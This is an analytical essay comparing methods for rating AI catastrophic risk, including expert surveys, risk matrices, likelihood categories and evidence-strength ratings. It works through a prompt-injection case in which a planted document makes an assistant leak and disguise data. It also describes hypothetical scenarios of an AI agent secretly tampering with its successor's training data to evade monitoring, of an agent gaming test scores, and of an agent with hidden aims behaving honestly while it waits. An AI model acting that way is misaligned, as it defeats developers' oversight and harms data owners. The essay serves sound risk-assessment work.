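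For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. These are the definitions for two of the ten kinds of harm on the scale:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
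| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that ran the survey, told experts to use the highest level if several kinds of harm were possible. A risk therefore counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs $100 billion, or does comparable damage of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy.

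Experts gave their percentages for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments keep their existing practices but add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Neither scenario gives an unmitigated likelihood as nuclear engineers use the term, because even business as usual includes existing safeguards.

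Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
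| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. At that rate, a catastrophe from each of the 18 risks would count as "anticipated" on the Department of Energy's scale for nuclear facilities. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance over five years. That is just over 1% a year, which would also count as "anticipated".

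### A million deaths or $100 billion

The two numerical thresholds for a catastrophe, a million deaths and $100 billion in damage, are far apart. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so they would treat a million deaths as a loss of over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage, so it would have qualified as a catastrophe. Someone who reads "10% chance of catastrophe" and pictures a million deaths could be imagining something much worse than the experts had in mind.

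Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The scale also omits losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The financial threshold for a catastrophe was originally $10 billion, but a pilot test with six experts showed that this was too low, partly because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no correct level to choose, and rounding up would have added to the estimated probability of catastrophe.

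### Eighteen risks at 10% each

Combining the 18 probabilities into a single figure for AI as a whole requires knowing how the catastrophes depend on one another. If each had a 10% chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If either all of them happened or none did, it would be 10%.

Most plausible cases lie between these. For example, suppose there is a one in five chance that developers race ahead with weak controls, and each catastrophe has a 42% chance if they do and a 2% chance if they don't. Each catastrophe then has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 44%.

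| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Independent | 85% |
| Linked by the shared cause described above | 44% |
| Complete overlap | 10% |

The published figures narrow the range for the combined chance of a catastrophe a little. The estimate for dangerous capabilities alone is 21.5%, so the combined chance is at least that if the estimates are taken at face value. If the categories were independent, with the top five at their published values and the other 13 at 10% each, the combined chance would be 91%.

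Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one because the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories themselves also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters twice. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competition between developers is more a cause of other catastrophes than a separate one, since it leads companies to release unsafe systems.

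### What an average of 10% can conceal

Each figure is the average of the experts' answers, and an average can differ greatly from a typical answer. If nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and a tenth puts it at 82%, the average is 10%, though none of them gave that figure. On severity, the surveyed experts disagreed most about how much probability to assign to catastrophe.

The researchers published a 95% confidence interval for each average, such as 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. These intervals show how much each average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far such experts might be from the truth.

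The form may have influenced the answers. An expert with no idea what would happen might have spread the points evenly over the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest average in the survey. There is no evidence that many experts did this, but the ratings for the welfare of AI systems show that experts can fill in a percentage without having a clear judgment. The ten kinds of harm did not include harm to AI systems, and several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. The researchers left this risk out of their main charts, but the claim that each of the 24 risks has at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe still includes it.

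The estimates also depend on which experts gave them. Experts rated only risks within their own expertise, which are probably the ones that worry them most. The number of qualified raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 20% of them completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

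They also describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, an estimate of 10% would be consistent with any forecast from 1% to 100%. The forecasting question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, so its threshold is much lower than theirs for deaths and higher for financial losses. Forecasting tournaments produced far lower probabilities, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths.

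MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the survey, states that most established risk frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The paper supports a similar claim with two American frameworks for dam safety. No dam regulator would accept a 10% chance of a million deaths, but the comparison treats the 10% as a measured risk. In a footnote, the researchers more accurately describe their figures as summaries of expert belief and not "calibrated real-world frequencies".

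### How an average of 2.55 hides the worst outcome

The survey's other headline measure, average severity, has a more basic flaw. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation with the example in the first row below. The second row is a hypothetical risk added here for comparison.

| Risk | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech's example | 20% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
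| Comparison | 15% | 30% | 40% | 15% | 0% |

The first risk has an average severity of 2.55, found by multiplying each level's number, from 1 to 5, by its probability and adding the results (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25). The second risk also averages 2.55, although it has no chance of causing a catastrophe. The averages are equal because the calculation treats a catastrophe as only five times as bad as a negligible harm. Stevens warned that an average of ordinal ratings is inaccurate when the steps between them are unequal.

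If each level is instead ten times as bad as the one before, the first risk's average becomes 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.15 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 10,000, or about 683. Even tenfold steps are too small for the survey's scale, on which financial losses increase about a hundredfold with each level.

| Value of the five levels | MIT FutureTech's example | Comparison | Catastrophe's share of the first average |
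|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 10% |
| Tenfold steps from 1 to 10,000 | 683 | 193 | 73% |
| Hundredfold steps from 1 to 100 million | 5.2 million | 154,000 | 97% |

With hundredfold steps, the first risk is more than thirty times as bad as the second, almost entirely because of the 5% chance of catastrophe.

The project's chart makes the comparison worse. It plots average severity on the horizontal axis and the chance of at least "substantial" harm, which starts at a single casualty, on the vertical axis. That chance is 50% for the first risk and 55% for the second, so the second would appear directly above the first, closer to the corner that MIT FutureTech says needs immediate attention. More accurate estimates would not prevent this rank reversal.

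Changes in the average are just as hard to interpret. Pragmatic mitigations lowered average severity by a median of 0.44 points. That could mean 11 percentage points moved from "catastrophic" to "negligible", which could save a million lives, or 44 percentage points moved from "minor" to "negligible", which would prevent some injuries.

The project also publishes the chance of catastrophe for each risk and the average distribution over all five levels. These are much more useful than the average severity. For example, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers have the same average severity, 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe differ by five percentage points.

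### A risk matrix with numerical bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment take an approach closer to nuclear engineering in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). A team describes particular scenarios for one AI system, step by step, rather than the broad risks covered in the survey. The method includes a spreadsheet for assessors to fill in.

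To find scenarios, the team works through a list of the system's capabilities, its dangerous knowledge, its access to tools and other resources, and the parts of society it could harm. The team considers harm from things the system does well, such as writing a convincing scam, and from things it does badly, such as misjudging a financial market. It then rates the likelihood and severity of each scenario and looks up the combination in this matrix, where 9 is the highest risk level:

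| Chance during the assessment period | 1+ deaths | 20+ deaths | 700+ deaths | 40,000+ deaths | 3.5 million+ deaths | 500 million+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
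| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Below 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The six severity levels run from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic". Each also has thresholds for other harms, including financial loss and unemployment. The team sets the assessment period, such as one or five years, so every likelihood has a stated unit of exposure, which NVIDIA's 1-to-64 score lacks.

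The tables still need work. No likelihood band covers chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 trillion. The financial thresholds mostly equate one death with $10 million, but the fourth level pairs 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, or $1 million per death. That level also requires 12 million people to lose work for a year, while the more severe fifth level requires only 15,000, which must be a mistake.

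The labels also differ from the survey's. A million deaths or a $100 billion loss would be only "devastating" on this scale, the fourth of six levels, although either meets the survey's definition of "catastrophic".

### A poisoned document

Wisakanto and colleagues trace one attack without rating it. An AI assistant answers questions by searching a collection of documents, and an attacker adds a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves this document during a routine task, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to the attacker.

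The following ratings use made-up probabilities to show how a team could complete the example for one company over one year. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Probability | Evidence a team could use |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets the document into the collection | 0.3 | Records of earlier attempts |
| The assistant retrieves it and obeys | 0.3 | Tests with planted documents |
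| A filter on outgoing messages misses the data | 0.1 | Tests of the filter |
| The leak costs $10 million to $200 million | 0.5 | Costs of similar leaks |

The product is 0.0045, or about 1 in 220. A loss of this size is at the lowest severity level, so the scenario gets a risk level of 3.

This calculation resembles the one for the chemical reactor and can go wrong in the same way. If the hidden instructions also tell the assistant to disguise the data, the filter might miss it nearly every time. The chance of a costly leak would then rise to almost 1 in 22, and the risk level to 4. At the chemical plant, a plugged pipe disabled two safeguards by accident, but here an attacker is looking for a way to disable them. Testing the filter on ordinary leaks would give little evidence of how well it works against such an attacker.

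The team has to log its reasoning for each scenario, including the steps, the assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. The log must also include the exact version of the AI system and how much access the assessors had to it. A reviewer could then see that the figure of 0.1 came from tests on ordinary leaks.

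But the method's best feature, its record of the strength of knowledge, appears only in the log and does not affect the rating, so anyone who reads only the summary misses it.

### Taking the highest rating

Members of a team using this method first make separate estimates. If these differ widely, they compare their reasoning and may revise, as in the Delphi survey. Wisakanto and colleagues then have the team keep the highest well-justified estimate, whereas the survey averages the final answers. If nine assessors say 2% and a tenth can defend 82%, averaging gives 10%, while Wisakanto and colleagues' method gives the top likelihood band.

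They also assign each part of the system the highest risk level among its scenarios, and the highest of these becomes the overall rating. This avoids averaging ordinal numbers and keeps many harmless scenarios from diluting a dangerous one. It's a sensible rule for deciding what to investigate first.

The overall rating is a poor measure of total risk because a system with one scenario at level 6 gets the same rating as a system with fifty, though a separate table counts the scenarios in each cell.

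The highest rating also tends to increase as a team rates more scenarios. Suppose every scenario deserves a 5, but the team has a 10% chance of mistakenly rating any one of them 6. The chance that the overall rating is 6 is 65% with 10 scenarios and 96% with 30. A developer that assessed its model more thoroughly could therefore appear to have the more dangerous model. The method has eleven protocols of varying depth, and each assessment includes a code for the protocol used, so readers should compare ratings only if the codes match.

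### Does the matrix put risks in the right order?

These hypothetical scenarios test the matrix against expected loss, here measured in deaths:

| Scenario | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 50,000 | 6,000 | 8 |
| B | 0.9% | 400 million | 3.6 million | 7 |
| C | 1 in 20,000 | 600 million | 30,000 | 7 |
| D | 1 in 50 million | 600 million | 12 | 6 |

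Scenario A gets a higher rating than B, although B's expected loss is 600 times as large. Giving extra weight to catastrophes can't justify this, because B is also the worse catastrophe. The error arises because each likelihood step is a factor of ten, while the step from the fourth severity level to the fifth is a factor of nearly 90. Scenarios C and D are only one level apart, although C is 2,500 times as likely as D and would kill as many people.

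The survey's results show the same problem with more familiar numbers. Suppose each catastrophe is just large enough to meet the survey's definition, which puts it in the matrix's fourth severity column. Pragmatic mitigations reduce the chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competition between developers. Dangerous capabilities stay at risk level 8 as their probability falls from 21.5% to 12%, while competition drops to level 7 as its probability falls from 16.6% to 7%.

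Numerical bands at least make these errors visible. A critic can calculate that B is worse than A, which would be impossible if the matrix used only the labels "likely" and "extreme".

### How far should the numbers go?

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that broad bands reduce false precision, and that waiting for better evidence could lead people to neglect serious dangers. They prefer a rough answer about the most important risks to an exact answer about minor ones. They concede that different teams may not reproduce each other's estimates, that people have trouble telling small probabilities apart, and that forecasts of events that have never happened are hard to check.

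They also criticize AI developers' safety policies for reducing complicated risks to coarse categories, though their own method ends with a single digit. The log is a reasonable answer to the same objection to their method, but only if people read it.

When a team multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a scenario, the uncertainties multiply too. Suppose four steps must all occur for a scenario to kill 10 million people, and the team knows only that each has a probability between 3% and 30%. The probability of the whole scenario could then be anywhere from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 120. Across that ten-thousandfold range, the risk level would change only from 5 to 7. The errors would partly cancel if they were unrelated, but not if the team was too optimistic about every step. Because the matrix compresses the range, the rating looks stable, and the team may not realize how uncertain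 its estimate is.

Wisakanto and colleagues reply that for global catastrophes, the size of the harm and a plausible way for it to happen matter more than a precise probability. This is right for deciding whether a risk deserves any attention, but it does not help someone decide how much to spend. Halving the risk in scenario C would save an expected 15,000 lives and halving it in scenario D would save six, so a government should be willing to pay far more to halve the risk in C.

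Experts at a meeting in Oxford took a middle position, favoring quantitative modeling where possible and systematic qualitative modeling elsewhere. SaferAI, which graded the developers' safety frameworks, also advocates modeling how AI could cause harm, but describes its own work on loss of control as more qualitative.

The poisoned document example supports this division. A company can plant a hundred test documents and count how often the assistant follows their instructions. For an AI system that hides harmful aims from its developers, a team could still list the steps and ask which safeguard would interrupt each one. But there is no comparable test for the first probability, that the system has such aims, and putting a number on it would add little to the description.

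The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk but lets them choose the format. They can use a risk matrix, a risk score or a probability distribution, and can give the estimate in words or numbers. One developer could report a harm as "unlikely" with "high" impact while another gave a percentage range and a loss in euros, and a regulator would have no common scale for comparing them.

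## Whether likelihood categories suit failures that have not happened

A regulator who has to compare one developer's "unlikely" with another's percentage needs to know what each estimate means in numbers, what records support it, what decision depends on it and who checks it. The answers vary widely:

| Rating | Meaning in numbers | Supporting records | Decision it affects | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
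| US nuclear facilities | Ranges per year, mostly a factor of 100 wide | Failure rates for equipment and human error | Which accidents get closer study; dose decides most safeguards | The Department of Energy, which approves the analysis |
| Chemical plants | Each company's own, often tenfold steps per year | Tests of valves and alarms, where companies keep them | Whether to add a safeguard | Usually the company, sometimes a regulator |
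| NVIDIA's hazard score | None | None specified | None; a separate category decides who approves a model | NVIDIA |
| Anthropic's misalignment rating | None published | Tests of models, experiments on training, known incidents | Whether benefits outweigh risks | METR, using what Anthropic shares |

A mistaken likelihood does the least harm at a nuclear facility, because it seldom changes which safeguards the contractor needs. At a chemical plant, the calculated frequency can decide whether the company buys another shutdown system, but engineers can test the relief valves that the calculation relies on. Anthropic has used its ratings to argue that the benefits of its work outweigh the risks, so a mistake could matter a great deal, and no comparably simple test would reveal it. The MIT survey's percentages cover a clear period of five years, but they aren't based on accident records either.

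Outside checks on AI developers are also weaker. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication.

### How much a clean record can prove

If a failure has never happened, the only thing to count is the time systems have run without it, measured in system-years (one system running for one year). Suppose the failure happens at a constant rate of r per system-year, and independent systems of the same kind have run for a total of n system-years. The chance of no failures in that time is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if there have been no failures, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

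This table applies the rule to the Department of Energy's categories.

| To show that a failure is no worse than | Its rate must be below | Failure-free system-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 1 in 100 a year | 300 |
| Extremely unlikely | 1 in 10,000 a year | 30,000 |
| Beyond extremely unlikely | 1 in 1 million a year | 3 million |

A system-year is hard to define for AI. Suppose a developer runs a million copies of a model for four months without a catastrophe and then replaces the model. Counting every copy gives about 333,000 system-years and an upper bound of 9 catastrophes per million copies per year. The bound for each copy is low, but with a million copies running, the bound for the whole fleet is 9 catastrophes a year. Counting the fleet as one system gives the same bound, 3 divided by a third of a year, because extra copies increase the evidence and the exposure by the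 same factor.

The copies aren't independent, either. They share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior, so a flaw in one is present in all of them. Because they work on different tasks, they provide evidence about failures that an odd request could trigger, but almost none about a failure that requires a situation no copy has been in yet, such as control over the training of the next model. If every copy entered that situation at once, they could all fail.

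Pooling the experience of several developers helps only a little. If ten developers had each run advanced models for three years, and an analyst counted each developer's successive models as one system, the record would be 30 system-years. The bound would then be 1 in 10 a year, which is still well inside "anticipated". The calculation also assumes that new models are no more dangerous than old ones, although developers replace models largely to get more capable ones.

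A short record can still make very high rates implausible. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds between a rate of 1 in 10 a year and a rate of 1 in 10,000. After 30 system-years without a failure, the chance that the higher rate is right falls to about 5%. But if the two rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the same record barely changes the odds, because a record without failures was nearly certain at either rate. An analyst therefore needs a much longer record to choose among the lower likelihood categories than to move a failure out of the top one.

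The bound is the lowest limit on the rate that counting alone can support. There can be good reasons to believe the rate is much lower, so the bound doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. For example, we can know that a pocket calculator won't sabotage a laboratory without 3 million years of records, because it isn't capable of doing so. METR agreed with Anthropic's "low" rating in October mainly for a similar reason, the models' limited capabilities.

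Developers can run millions of tests in a short time, but this may not make up for the lack of years of experience. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the most severe behavior may appear in only a few edge cases, which makes it hard to sample. If one task in ten million gives a model an opportunity to take a dangerous action, a million randomly chosen test tasks have only about a 10% chance of including such a task, while a billion real tasks would include about a hundred. Developers can construct edge cases deliberately, but only those they think of, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that a model may behave differently outside the laboratory.

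### One failure, several categories

A failure that happens once in a million tasks happens 1,000 times a year if people give the model a billion tasks a year. An assessor who used the nuclear scale's category names without its unit could put this failure in any of three categories.

| Exposure | Expected failures | Category |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 0.000001 | Bottom edge of "extremely unlikely" |
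| One person's 2,000 tasks in a year | 0.002 | Unlikely |
| All users' billion tasks in a year | 1,000 | Anticipated |

The same thing happened with the icy steps, but exposure can grow much faster for software than for a household. If use of the model grows a hundredfold, its annual likelihood rating can rise by a whole category without any change to the model.

The rating also depends on which event the assessor has in mind. Most of the 1,000 failures might be trivial. If one in a million of them led to a disaster, the chance of a disaster would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is "unlikely". An accurate report could therefore rate the same flaw "extremely unlikely", "anticipated" and "unlikely", and readers would need to know the unit and the event behind each rating.

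No choice of unit helps much if the system decides when to fail. An AI agent with hidden aims might complete a billion tasks honestly while waiting for one good opportunity. Its failure rate per task would look reassuringly low, but would not predict what the agent would do when the opportunity came.

### Is it plausible that an AI agent would tamper with its successor?

The rest of the comparison uses one hypothetical scenario. A developer lets an AI agent prepare the training data for its next model. The agent secretly alters the data so that the next model will hide its actions from the developer's monitoring. Reviewers miss the change, and the developer releases the new model. The comparison assumes that nobody has recorded such a case.

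Under the Department of Energy's rules, an analyst may exclude an accident as "not plausible" if physical laws rule it out, or if it would require many unlikely human actions that nobody has a reason to take.

Physical laws don't help here, because none prevents software from changing a file it can open. Denying the agent permission to edit the data would be a safeguard, and the argument must not depend on safeguards. The agent may not be clever enough to deceive the reviewers, but that would be a finding about one model, not a law of nature.

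The test about motives was written for people, so applying it to an AI agent is already a stretch. An agent that wanted the next model to escape oversight would have a reason for every step. Because the test sets aside intent to cause harm, it cannot screen out a system that may have harmful aims. The scenario would pass the test even if the agent meant well. Suppose the developer tells the agent to raise the next model's test scores. The agent finds that examples teaching the model to report its own mistakes lower the scores, so it removes them. Its motive is "short of intent to cause harm", and analysts must consider motives of that kind.

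The scenario therefore stays in the analysis. At a nuclear facility, the safeguards the contractor needs would then depend on how severe the consequences are. By the same logic, the developer would have to restrict the agent's edits or check them independently, even without knowing how likely tampering is. This is probably the part of nuclear practice most worth copying, because it does not require a likelihood estimate, which nobody has.

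However, a developer that looked only at the worst consequence could end up applying its strictest safeguards to almost everything. A nuclear analyst starts with an inventory, which limits how much can be released. A building that holds two kilograms of plutonium cannot release three. AI has no comparable limit on the harm a scenario could do, and the plausibility tests would exclude very few scenarios. Some judgment of likelihood is hard to avoid, if only to decide what to work on first.

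A team can rate only the scenarios it has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes the uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them, from "radical uncertainty", in which they cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. Regulators of a new drug already know what liver damage is, and mainly need to learn how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, some of the harms may not be on anyone's list, and a team cannot assign those either a category or a percentage.

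### The case for rating it anyway

Julian Talbot, who helped build a commercial platform for making risk matrices, defends them as a quick way to sort risks and start a discussion that is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) treats the ratings only as an order of priority. They inform a decision but don't determine it, and choosing safeguards requires a separate comparison of costs and benefits.

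Talbot insists that a team define a risk before rating it, by naming the source, the event, the asset at risk and the consequence. "AI sabotage" would not meet this requirement, but the tampering scenario does, because it includes an agent (the source) that alters (the event) training data (the asset) so that the next model evades monitoring (the consequence).

Suppose the developer's safety team rates this scenario with the Department of Energy's annual ranges and example ranks, and its own severity scale. One member proposes "extremely unlikely" because reviewers check the data. A colleague asks how much they check and learns that it is 2%. The team settles on "unlikely" and a high severity, which gives rank I, a situation of major concern. A manager who reads the result learns that tampering deserves attention before lesser problems. If the team keeps good notes, the manager also learns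 that reviewers check 2% of the data, which may be more useful than the rank.

Talbot gives a more ordinary example of this kind of correction, in which a hypothetical team rates a minor injury from a leaking kitchen pipe as "unlikely". The team then checks old incident reports, finds more than seven such injuries in ten years and changes the rating to "possible". The correction came from the reports, but the team might not have checked them if it hadn't had to choose a category.

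Where an organization has no such reports, Talbot suggests using the experience of similar organizations, but there is none for the tampering scenario. The remaining benefits, on Talbot's account, are a useful discussion, a rough order of priority and a benchmark to compare with later incidents. For example, if the team writes down that it expects reviewers to catch altered data and they later miss some, the team learns before any catastrophe that its rating was too optimistic.

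Leaving scenarios unrated also has drawbacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually convey uncertainty through narrative or a set of scenarios, which makes them hard to use for setting priorities or comparing policies. Assessors can also use a structured method to find assumptions that a narrative omits. Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, have assessors take one capability at a time, imagine it at the highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. By applying this method to the tampering scenario, the developer would learn how good at deception an agent must be before the scenario becomes realistic, and could then test for that level.

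Talbot expects independent teams to reach similar or identical rankings if they define the risks and categories well, but the ammonia teams give this only limited support. They agreed more on how to rank accidents than on how frequent the accidents were, and they had far more relevant experience than anyone has with AI tampering.

Talbot's view on multiplying the two scores has also changed. In 2017, Talbot wrongly wrote that multiplying them would give the same priorities as adding them. In *Yet another article about risk matrices* (2023), Talbot warns that multiplication "sets them up to fail".

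Talbot also argues that many successful organizations use matrices, but unsuccessful ones may use them just as often. Talbot acknowledges that there is little research on the benefits, and the peer-reviewed literature does not supply the missing evidence. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) lists the main benefits that others attribute to matrices, which are that they seem easy to construct, explain and score. These benefits explain why people like matrices, but they don't show that matrices lead to better decisions.

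### Feeling better or deciding better

Douglas Hubbard, a decision-analysis consultant, considers that difference decisive. He and Evans criticized scoring methods in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010). *Analysis Placebo* (Hubbard and Samuelson, 2009) covers the evidence in more detail and compares popular methods to the brandy that freezing mountaineers once drank, which made them feel warmer while their bodies lost heat faster.

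Hubbard and Samuelson use the decision scientist Robert Clemen's distinction between weakly effective methods, which satisfy their users, and strongly effective methods, which measurably improve outcomes, for example by reducing accidents. They cite one experiment in which gathering more information eventually made decisions worse while people's confidence kept rising. In another, discussion continued to raise confidence after it had stopped improving decisions. This is a serious problem for Talbot's defense, because a safety team may leave its workshop more confident about tampering without knowing any more about it.

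In their closest test of a popular method, teams chose among college applicants, and the researchers already knew which choices were best. Teams that used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which turns comparisons between pairs of options into weights, chose no better than the others and sometimes worse, but they were more satisfied with the results. The Analytic Hierarchy Process is not a risk matrix, so this is only indirect evidence that matrices satisfy their users without improving decisions.

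Scores also cluster. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* reports Hubbard's finding that 75% of scores on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. Talbot replies that most real risks do belong in the middle, because organizations fix frequent disasters and don't record trivial problems. That is reasonable for ordinary business risks, but an unprecedented catastrophe belongs at the ends of the likelihood and severity scales, and people seem most reluctant to give those scores.

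*Risk Matrices, Lie Factors, Misconceptions, and Other Obstacles to Measuring Risk*, a chapter from Hubbard's book on cybersecurity, describes an alternative that keeps the judgments but replaces each component of a matrix, including the categories, with a quantitative one. For the tampering scenario, the team could break the annual probability into steps, each conditional on the ones before it. All the numbers here are made up.

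| Step | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has an aim that would favor tampering | 1% (could be 0.01% to 30%) | Judgment |
| It tries to tamper during the year | 50% | Judgment |
| Reviewers miss the altered data | 20% | Tests with planted files |
| The next model learns to hide its actions and passes its tests | 20% | Experiments on small models |

The best estimate is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000 a year. Uncertainty about the first step alone gives a range from 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 170. The team's "unlikely" category covered the best estimate and the top of this range but not the bottom, and readers could not tell from the word how wide the range was.

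Suppose a release of the altered model would cause $100 billion in losses, and the developer could spend $5 million a year to improve its reviews so that they missed only 5% of altered data. The improvement would prevent three quarters of the expected loss, whatever the first probability is.

| Probability that the agent has such an aim | Expected loss per year | Loss prevented by better reviews |
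|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| 1% | $20 million | $15 million |
| 30% | $600 million | $450 million |

The manager learns from the calculation that better reviews are worth buying if the best estimate is right, but not if the agent is very unlikely to have such an aim. The manager could not have learned this from rank I. The calculation also shows that the decision depends heavily on a number based on judgment alone. The percentages therefore make the team's ignorance easier to see here, although reporting only "1 in 5,000" would hide it.

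Hubbard's evidence gives this approach limited support. Dividing a very uncertain quantity into parts improves estimates, but Hubbard and Samuelson note that the study they cite shows this only when people know how the parts combine mathematically. An agent that wants to tamper would look for changes that reviewers miss, so the 20% may be far too low. Training can also make experts' probabilities more accurate, but it relies on questions with known answers, and it would take thousands of them to tell whether an expert's "1 in 5,000" should have been "1 in 500".

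In their most relevant comparison, which covers more than a hundred NASA missions, simulations and historical models forecast costs, delays and mission failures better than scientists and engineers who used ordinal scores. This comparison was possible because the missions had outcomes. A catastrophe that has never happened has no outcome to test against, so no method, including Hubbard's, can yet meet the standard of strong effectiveness for it. The developer can still apply the standard to parts of the scenario, for example by testing which method better predicts how many planted files the reviewers will miss.

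### Rating the evidence separately

Some risk researchers would let the team keep its probability but require it to say how good the evidence is. Goerlandt and Reniers distinguish uncertainty about the outcome from uncertainty about the evidence. A degree of belief of 1 in 5,000 expresses uncertainty about the outcome, but the assessor could have based it on a thousand test results or on a hunch.

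Aven (2017), in *Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects*, proposes extending risk matrices with judgments about the strength of knowledge, a ranking of the assumptions behind the analysis, and special attention to possible surprises. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to AI, rating knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. The rating helps a decision-maker choose whether to collect more data, go ahead or change the plan. The paper stresses that weak knowledge does not mean a bad assessment.

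The label for strength of knowledge needs careful rules. Under an early scheme by Flage and Aven, knowledge is strong if four conditions are met: the assumptions are very reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree and the models predict well. It is weak if one or more of these is clearly lacking, and medium in between. Goerlandt and Reniers checked all 16 combinations of good and poor evidence and found that 14 could count as either medium or weak. Under a later version, knowledge was weak only if all four conditions were unmet, which removed the ambiguity but made all 14 medium.

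There are no data on agents with the aims described in the tampering scenario, so the early scheme could rate knowledge about it as weak. If the experts broadly agreed, the later scheme would rate that knowledge as medium, although nobody would know anything more.

Goerlandt and Reniers therefore rate data, models, expert judgments and assumptions separately, and leave the overall verdict to the decision-maker. They also recommend keeping the evidence for probability separate from the evidence for consequences. The same approach can be used to rate two steps of the tampering scenario separately. These ratings apply their criteria to invented findings.

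| Evidence | Does the agent have such an aim? | Would reviewers miss altered data? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Weak: no recorded cases | Strong: 500 carefully planted files |
| Models | Weak: no tested theory of when such aims arise | Not used |
| Judgments | Medium: half of the experts' peers would agree | Strong: nearly all would agree |
| Assumptions | Weak: the answer depends on the agent behaving the same way when nobody is watching | Weak: the answer depends on planted files resembling real tampering |

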